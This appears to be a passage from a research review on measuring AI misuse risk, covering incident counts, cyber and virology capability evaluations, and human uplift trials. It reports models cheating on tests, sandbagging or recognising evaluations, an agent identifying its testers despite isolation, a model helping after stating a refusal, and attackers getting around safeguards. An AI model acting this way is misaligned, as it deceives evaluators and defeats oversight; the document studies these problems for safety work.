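Some cases are hard to grade. In Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks describe a ransomware attacker who claimed, while negotiating with them, to have used leading AI models. An attacker's claim would normally count as "suspected", and an extortionist has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but a statement from the main investigator can count as "confirmed" if there is other evidence.

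### Why the totals differ so much

The AI Incident Database is more established and has a broader scope. It catalogues events in which AI harmed people or society, whether or not anyone intended the harm. It held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it, and its entry numbers have since passed 1,800. Some entries involve no malicious user. In one, a Claude model reportedly broke into a real company during a security test because the company's web address matched a fictional target's.

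The database shows the disagreement over a disputed case rather than giving the case a single grade. Its entry on GTG-1002, for example, says that the group "allegedly" got around Claude's safeguards, and links to sceptical articles as well as those that repeat Anthropic's account. This makes it harder to count how many cases have good evidence. The database also depends on people submitting reports, and MIT researchers who classify its entries warn that this inevitably makes the sample somewhat biased.

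Other collections use different units. The OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) is a single entry in an incident monitor, but it summarises a security firm's report about many attackers. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* counts research findings as well as real attacks, which brings its total to 7,725. Anyone who quotes a total therefore needs to say what counts as one incident.

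### The attacks nobody counts

Many attacks never become public, and those that do come to light largely by chance. In spring 2026 a ransomware gang called Aur0ra used the coding assistant Cursor to help break into at least seven companies. Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* reports that a security firm learned of this only because the gang had left a server containing 28 chat sessions exposed. Reuters contacted six of the victims, and none responded.

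Similarly, researchers discovered an automated attack on Taiwan's government when they found an archive of the attackers' files online. They could not tell which model the attackers had used, according to Tom's Hardware. If the attackers had stored their files more carefully, both cases might have gone uncounted.

This makes growth in published reports hard to interpret. If there were 1,000 AI-assisted attacks every year and the published share rose from 8% to 20%, reports would rise from 80 to 200 with no increase in attacks. Interest in AI could cause such a rise, since investigators now look for signs of it and journalists want to write about it. A single disclosure can also noticeably raise a small count. All five entries for February 2024, nearly a fifth of that year's total, are state-linked groups that used ChatGPT.

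The count could also fall while the number of attacks rises, because companies may stop writing about AI-assisted hacking as it becomes ordinary.

### No comparison with attacks that do not use AI

Comparing Miessler's 80 cases for 2025 with the total in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is almost no help in estimating how often attackers use AI. The report covers more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police and insurers. Miessler's count is equal to about 0.3% of that total, but most of the 31,000 incidents never became public stories, and the people who investigate a breach often can't tell whether a model helped.

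Verizon's findings on AI draw on the same banned accounts as Anthropic's, so they are not an independent check. They also include a comparison with known malicious software. The typical technique that users asked Claude about was already used by 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main impact is "currently operational", meaning that it automates familiar attacks and lets hackers carry out more of them.

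Without similar records for hackers who do not use AI, even simple figures are hard to interpret. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement might seem few, but the model may not have helped much with it, hackers may have preferred to do it by hand, or many may never have got into a network at all. Guru and colleagues also say that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a well-resourced group. But they are comparing techniques that people asked a model about with techniques that earlier groups used in real attacks, and asking about a technique is much easier than using it.

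### What the counts can establish

At least 146 published operations since 2023 have confirmed evidence of AI use, and the true number is almost certainly higher.

The counts also give good evidence that the role of AI has changed. No 2024 report on Miessler's list describes AI carrying out part of an attack itself, but 79 reports from 2026 do. Greater interest in the subject is unlikely to explain all of this increase, because an attack run by AI would have been even bigger news in 2024 than in 2026. The proportion, 45% of the 2026 reports, is less reliable, because such attacks are still more likely to attract attention than a hacker using a chatbot to correct an email.

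Counts can also help people decide what to test. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that to assess risk, evaluators need to study how attackers adopt the technology as well as measure a model's abilities. The banned accounts suggest, for instance, that evaluators should test whether models can disguise malware as well as whether they can find new flaws.

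Estimating how common AI-assisted attacks are, or how fast they are growing, would require different data. Firms that investigate breaches could record in every case whether they found signs of AI. Anthropic could run its old detection system alongside the new one to see how much of the increase comes from better detection. It could also let outsiders score a random sample of its accounts.

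## Tests of models on dangerous tasks

Records of misuse show only what people have already tried. A capability evaluation can show in advance what a model could help malicious users do, but evaluators can't test a model by letting it help start a real epidemic. They have to choose a safe task that takes similar skill, and the value of the result depends on how similar the two tasks are.

### How evaluators build a test

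Evaluators start with a threat model. For a virology test, this might be someone with basic laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous virus and finds the published methods, but can't work out why the experiments fail. Experienced virologists often know the reason, but much of this knowledge isn't written down. Evaluators look for steps like this, where skill is scarce, because help with an easy step adds little danger.

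Testers then need a task that represents that step. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. Many are about experiments that have gone wrong. The questions cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but leave out overtly hazardous material.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same task. Getting half the answers right could be a poor result on an easy test or a very good one on a hard test. The human baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came from experts, who answered questions in their own sub-fields that they had not helped to write or review, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

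Refusals and filters can hide a model's capabilities, so evaluators ask the developer to remove them. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also supplied a "railfree" version without the model's trained refusals. Evaluators don't need the developer's help with open-weight models. When one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tried again.

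The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Evaluators may take advice on this from the developer, who knows the model best. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI suggested elicitation methods, but that SecureBio kept control of the method.

Some results are easy to score, such as whether a simulated drone hit its target, but refusals make scoring harder. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right, it scores 7% when refusals count as failures and 70% when the evaluator leaves them out. The higher figure could overstate the model's ability, because the model may have refused the hardest questions. In a SecureBio test on dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered.

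Models sometimes say they are refusing a task and then help with it anyway. In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because it then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. Evaluators therefore have to check what the model did as well as its scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records, which found refusals and faulty tool use among the problems that can distort results.

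### Virology questions that models answer better than experts

Models have improved steadily on the VCT. The first three scores below come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks test results, and the last two come from SecureBio. Small differences between scores may reflect how each tester ran the questions.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
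| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |

These scores are high compared with people's, though they look mediocre on their own. In 2025, o3 already scored at the 95th percentile of the experts, according to AI Frontiers. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the full test. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

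"Every expert" means everyone in SecureBio's sample, and experts often answer only some of the questions in its tests. The best models still get nearly half the VCT wrong. A virologist might spot a bad answer, but a novice might not find out until an experiment failed, if at all.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in biology, but not on the VCT. Models can still score higher on the VCT, though they have already caught up with human experts on it.

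A knowledge test can show that a model gives good advice, but not that a person could follow it. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, equipment and patience, so researchers run trials with human participants.

SecureBio has added tests in which a model must carry out a task on a computer. One involves the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, although SecureBio says the method would be inconvenient for a malicious user. The version intended for release refused the task.

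### A simulated attack on a company network

Tests in cybersecurity can be more realistic, because a network built for a test can have real flaws. AISI uses two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each require one or two skills, such as finding a weakness in a website, and range from beginner level to problems that typically need more than ten years' experience. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack.

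AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 computers and servers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, taking over the network in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps shows differences between models that fail to take over the network, since one may stop at the second step and another at the thirtieth.

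AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* soon reported better results, with a newer version of Mythos Preview finishing in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported two for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

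With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test can't reliably rank models whose results are this close. It does distinguish them from earlier models, none of which finished it.

An attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the cheaper models are less capable. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model released seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a real network, a failed attempt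 could also alert the victim and cause the next one to fail.

Another AISI range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed very little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version finished in three of ten attempts.

### Finding people and guiding drones

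Anthropic's September 2026 tests cover work that intelligence analysts and weapons engineers do. In one test, models had to identify where 6,000 ordinary photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr were taken, without searching the web or reading location data in the files.

Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, meaning half its guesses were at least that close. Anthropic had no human results for these pictures, so it compared the model with published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a street scene. Players in the top division had a median error of 151 km.

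GeoGuessr players could look around and move through the scene, which should have helped them, but they saw different pictures from the ones the models saw. Anthropic's conclusion that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at this task is plausible, but confirming it would require testing people on the same photographs. Memory of famous pictures probably doesn't explain the result, because the models did similarly well on photographs newer than their training data.

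The median error may be the wrong measure of how much a model helps someone trying to find a person. A guess that is 37 km off is close on a global scale but of little use for finding a house. Mythos Preview came within 1 km on 23.7% of the photographs. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had almost identical median errors, 384 and 385 km, but Kimi K3 came within 1 km on 16.7% of the photographs and Sonnet 5 on 9.9%.

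Models also had to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their 2010 posts. The best median error was about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one model reliably got within 1 km for 135 users. Most of these users had revealed their location by mentioning places such as a university hall or a street, and Anthropic thinks 23 of the results were mostly lucky guesses. To check for memorisation, Anthropic gave the models some users' pseudonyms without their posts, and no model did better than guessing New York.

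In the drone test, Anthropic varied how difficult the target was. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings.

| Target | Claude Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Low-contrast colours | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Camouflaged, evading or among decoys | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
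| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 1.6% |

The 80% figure understates how good the finished software was, because it includes launches made while the model was still correcting its code. A model that missed twice and then hit ten times in a row would score 83%. However, the easiest setting is much easier than a battlefield, and Opus 5 hit the target on only a fifth of all its launches. Tests of dropping a payload and of flying with unreliable satellite navigation also produced good results in easy conditions and poor ones in hard conditions.

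Anthropic ran all of these weapons tests in simulation. The simulated camera images were simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier. However, real drones can carry better cameras, which would make it easier still. Anthropic also identified the target for the model at the start of the test. Someone building a weapon would still need materials and manufacturing equipment, which a language model can't supply.

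### The trouble with human baselines

People are expensive to test, so many human baselines are partly guesswork. The 20 hours given for "The Last Ones" is an estimate, not a measured time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest tasks matter most for judging the latest models, but only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Different experts could also have been faster or slower.

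Human baselines are still useful because they help researchers judge what a result implies for tasks they have not tested, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. If a model can do work that takes an expert a day, it can probably do some other jobs of that length, although some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for AI and some long ones are easy. METR also warns that many human-based tests stop being useful as models become very good.

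AISI has run into this problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, even with a deliberately small limit on computing. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle. AISI can tell from its tests that these models are ahead of earlier ones, but not by how much.

Comparing accuracy alone can also miss differences in speed. Anthropic gave models invented social media posts and had them work out which accounts belonged to the same person. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical sample of 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes. Someone who wants to monitor thousands of people may accept somewhat worse work at that speed.

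Outperforming experts is also different from giving uplift, because a model that performs worse than every virologist could still help a beginner a great deal.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A low score may reflect poor elicitation instead of a weak model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. Google researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

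Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. More training, better tools or a new way of using the model could always reveal an ability the evaluators missed.

Computing budgets have a similar effect. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model may process in one attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Many evaluations have used much smaller budgets, which would have made every model appear incapable of the full attack. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, leading models could complete narrow cyber tasks that would take a human expert about two hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens let them reach the same success rate on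 tasks that would take an expert 14 hours.

A low token limit cuts off long tasks first, because they need the most tokens. It also hides progress, since newer models make better use of a large budget. Well-funded attackers can afford larger token budgets than many evaluators use, and the same budget gets cheaper as prices fall.

More computing does not always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models with a wide range of amounts of computing. Raising the limit from its usual level to a much higher one increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points, but barely changed scores on a set of medical questions. The sensible approach is to keep raising the limit until the score levels off.

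Even when more tokens stop helping a model, the test set-up may still be limiting it. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after little progress, and the newer Mythos Preview levelled off near the end. More tokens alone would probably not have taken Sonnet 4.5 much further, but a better scaffold or a human partner might have.

Developers sometimes describe their results more confidently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* says the company tests dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". This is reasonable if it means the highest score among the model's available settings, but an inventive user might achieve more with other software and more attempts.

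### Models that recognise a test

A model might also score low because it recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the developer could then adopt weaker precautions than needed.

Some models have recognized signs that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. The agent also inferred who one of its human operators was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how the testers will grade it.

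Evaluators can't assume that a model behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested. But a model that notices a test won't necessarily fail it on purpose. It may try harder, or it might even agree to attack a simulated company because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In that case, the test would exaggerate its willingness to attack a real one.

Further training can sometimes force a model to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works best where people can supply examples of correct answers, such as known software flaws. Further training can't easily draw out a skill that no human has.

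The problem is somewhat smaller for misuse, because a malicious user can benefit only from abilities they manage to bring out. Evaluators need to do at least as well as that user, but they don't have to uncover everything the model could do. The test would still mislead them if the model held back during evaluation but worked normally for a criminal.

### How simulations can overstate the danger

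A model that does well on a test may do worse in the real world. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the end. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access.

Defences seem to matter. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of simulated networks, includes tests with defences in place. Leading AI agents completed a fair share of the attack tasks, but they were caught by honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder, and left signs that could alert defenders. They often failed partway through long attacks, and their results varied between runs.

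Feedback in a test can also be unrealistically good. In AISI's cyber tests, the model received feedback on whether it had completed the task, so it could keep trying until it succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this can help on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by nine without that feedback. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out, so repeated attempts would help them much less.

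A model can also succeed without using the skill the test was supposed to measure. AISI checked five leading models for forbidden shortcuts in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A model that finds the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test shows some ingenuity, but its success doesn't show that it could carry out the intended attack.

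Some evidence comes from real systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to search a trial version of the institute's research platform for weaknesses. They found several, including a previously unknown fault that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The platform was defended and had not been designed as a puzzle, but skilled people worked alongside the models. Realistic testing also carries risk, because agents in AISI's cyber tests have acted against real people and organisations.

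A test can therefore both understate a model's ability and overstate the danger. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do on the test task, but the harm somebody could cause with the model also depends on defences, equipment and the user. In the drone test, a better camera might raise the hit rate while a shortage of explosives still prevented an attack.

### What has changed since 2024

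When Barnett and Thiergart wrote, evaluators mostly had to explain why a poor score did not prove that a model was safe. The best models now score so well on cyberattacks and virology questions that even the lower bound on their abilities is worrying. Mythos Preview, for example, has taken over a small, undefended network. The dispute is now about how much such results matter outside the tests.

Evaluators have also improved their methods. Barnett and Thiergart recommended that outside testers receive models without safety training, and SecureBio's railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol, *GPT-5.6*, does this in part, giving results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score.

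The authors guessed, with much uncertainty, that future models might need less specialised scaffolding. AISI's experience supports this, since the latest models solved nearly all of its narrow tasks with a simple scaffold. Testers may now find it easier to avoid the kind of mistake that made GPT-4 Turbo look weak, but easier elicitation also helps malicious users.

They were more doubtful that tests could forecast dangerous abilities. Developers hope to see weaker abilities first as a warning, but a dangerous ability could appear between two tests or without the expected signs. In cybersecurity, weaker abilities did come first, and AISI watched models progress from beginner tasks to expert ones. The timing was harder to predict. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that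 estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Barnett and Thiergart argued that to judge misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, perhaps because they have access to model versions and tools that attackers lack. This condition has become harder to meet. Evaluators may have that advantage over an amateur using a closed model, but less of one over a state, and they lose most of it once a developer publishes the weights.

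AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tailored its tests to bring out their best performance, as a determined user could.

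## Experiments that measure how much AI helps people

In an uplift trial, researchers give people a task and compare those who have a model with those who don't. The trial resembles misuse more closely than a test of the model alone, because the result also depends on what people ask and what they manage to do with the answers.

### How an uplift trial works

Most trials recruit novices, because the main worry is that AI will let people do things that used to require years of training. In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to the model at random. If participants could choose, the most determined might all pick AI and do better for reasons unrelated to it.

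The comparison group can normally use the internet. Anthropic's reason is that AI's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. Allowing internet access also partly answers the marginal-risk objection, because help that people could have found with a search engine does not count as uplift. Researchers have to keep the comparison group from using AI, which is harder now that search engines show AI summaries.

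The researchers also have to define success, ideally publicly and before the trial, so that they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards. The people who judge the work should ideally not know which participants had access to AI.

OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, published early studies of this kind in January 2024, and neither study found that AI gave people a significant advantage over the internet alone. Participants in both studies produced only written answers, so the results could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory.

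### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

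Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and stopped both groups from asking other people for help.

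Participants received safety training but no scientific instructions. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that they had to work out for themselves which methods and equipment to use. They also had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

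The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
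| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. In that subset, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a fluke.

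Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. The AI group ordered materials for that task sooner, but it was no more likely to order the right ones because the models often gave wrong sequences and materials.

The heaviest AI users were not significantly better at growing cells than the lightest users, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

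The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This is a reason to check the result carefully, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and published their analysis code.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A trial can miss a real effect if too few people take part or too few succeed. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, and with only nine successes in total, one or two people's results could noticeably change the comparison between the groups.

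A short calculation shows how large an effect the trial could reliably detect. Suppose the true success rates were 6.6% without AI and 22% with it. With 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 76) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

A conventional test has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 15.5 percentage points, which added to 6.6% gives a threshold of about 22%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. That alone would lower the threshold to about 20%, but their exact method for small counts is stricter and raises it again.

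The trial was likely to detect an effect only if AI more than tripled the success rate. The researchers estimated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The P value for the main result was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. This is not the same as a 76% chance that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the ratio between the two success rates, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Because the interval excludes a tripling, the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on the whole sequence, but it is almost no evidence against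 a moderate one.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, which would turn 20 successes in 100 attempts into about 28. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true figure under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

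The researchers planned this analysis only after the main trial, and it assumes the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be informative about another. But it uses far more of the data than an analysis of only the nine people who finished every task. AI most likely helped modestly, though it may not have helped at all.

### Larger effects in written and computer-based trials

AI has made a bigger difference in trials where people work only on paper or on a computer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks AI companies, describes one such trial by Anthropic in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers,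 including OpenAI, whose own study dated from the previous year.

AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes Anthropic's findings, reports that people with Claude 4 models received "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. With groups this small, a few unusually able participants could explain some of the difference.

Anthropic's later virology trial also found a large effect. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, the average score rose from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a critical failure is a mistake that would ruin the attempt, as the name suggests, the average participant using Mythos Preview was still some way from success.

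*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest computer-based trial. In it, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts.

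Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. The total of 57 participants also makes the sample seem larger than it was, because ten people did all the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did one programming task each.

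Novices using AI often did worse than the AI alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%. Some novices presumably rejected good advice or chose badly when the models disagreed. A model's own score can therefore poorly predict how well a novice will do with its help.

On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored 28%, higher than the best model alone at 21%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and models working well together. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the result is hard to interpret.

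AI made no clear difference on the long virology problems, where people without it scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right source. If so, some of the uplift in other trials may come from faster searching, and people who already know what to read would gain less. This explanation is tentative because the participants' instructions for these problems accidentally omitted a required section.

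### Why a good plan may not lead to a working experiment

Part of the gap between these trials and the laboratory trial exists because the answer in a written trial is text, which the model can produce itself. Zhang and colleagues found signs that participants often pasted the model's writing into their answers, so such a trial measures partly the model and partly the participant's willingness to copy from it. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the text into careful work with living cells, and the popularity of YouTube suggests that watching somebody do this helps more than reading about it.

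The scoring method also affects how much AI appears to help. A written plan can earn marks for every good section even if one mistake would make it fail. The main measure in the laboratory trial gave no credit for partial success, so it missed much of the help that AI gave with earlier steps. The laboratory results look more like those of the written trials when judged by progress through the steps, although the effects still seem smaller.

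Mistakes also waste more time in a laboratory, where novices may spend days on a suggestion that an expert would reject. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason AI might help trained researchers more than beginners. No trial has yet established that it does, because the large studies recruited novices. If it does, testing only novices would miss some of the people AI helps most, such as biologists working outside their speciality.

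But the trials also differed in their participants, models and tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Measuring it directly would require the same people to plan an experiment and then carry it out.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that physical trials were probably needed to answer sceptics who think practical obstacles matter more than knowledge. Such trials remain rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure. The pilot was too small to settle the question.

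### Persuasion: AI against professionals

Persuasion is much easier to test realistically than biology, because researchers can let an AI try to change people's minds about ordinary political questions without much risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations.

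In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which persuader they had. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with the changes after a neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
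| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

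The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

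In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21p. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7p.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading matters more to a propagandist who wants to change someone's vote months later than to a fraudster, who needs the victim to be convinced only until the money arrives.

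These experiments measure whether AI can replace a persuader. No group of persuaders worked with AI's help, so the experiments do not measure uplift as defined earlier. For some kinds of misuse, replacement is more relevant than uplift. For example, the studio with 20 dating apps used Claude in place of hundreds of workers. Even the AI limited to human speed did as well as champion debaters, and an operator can run many copies of it at once.

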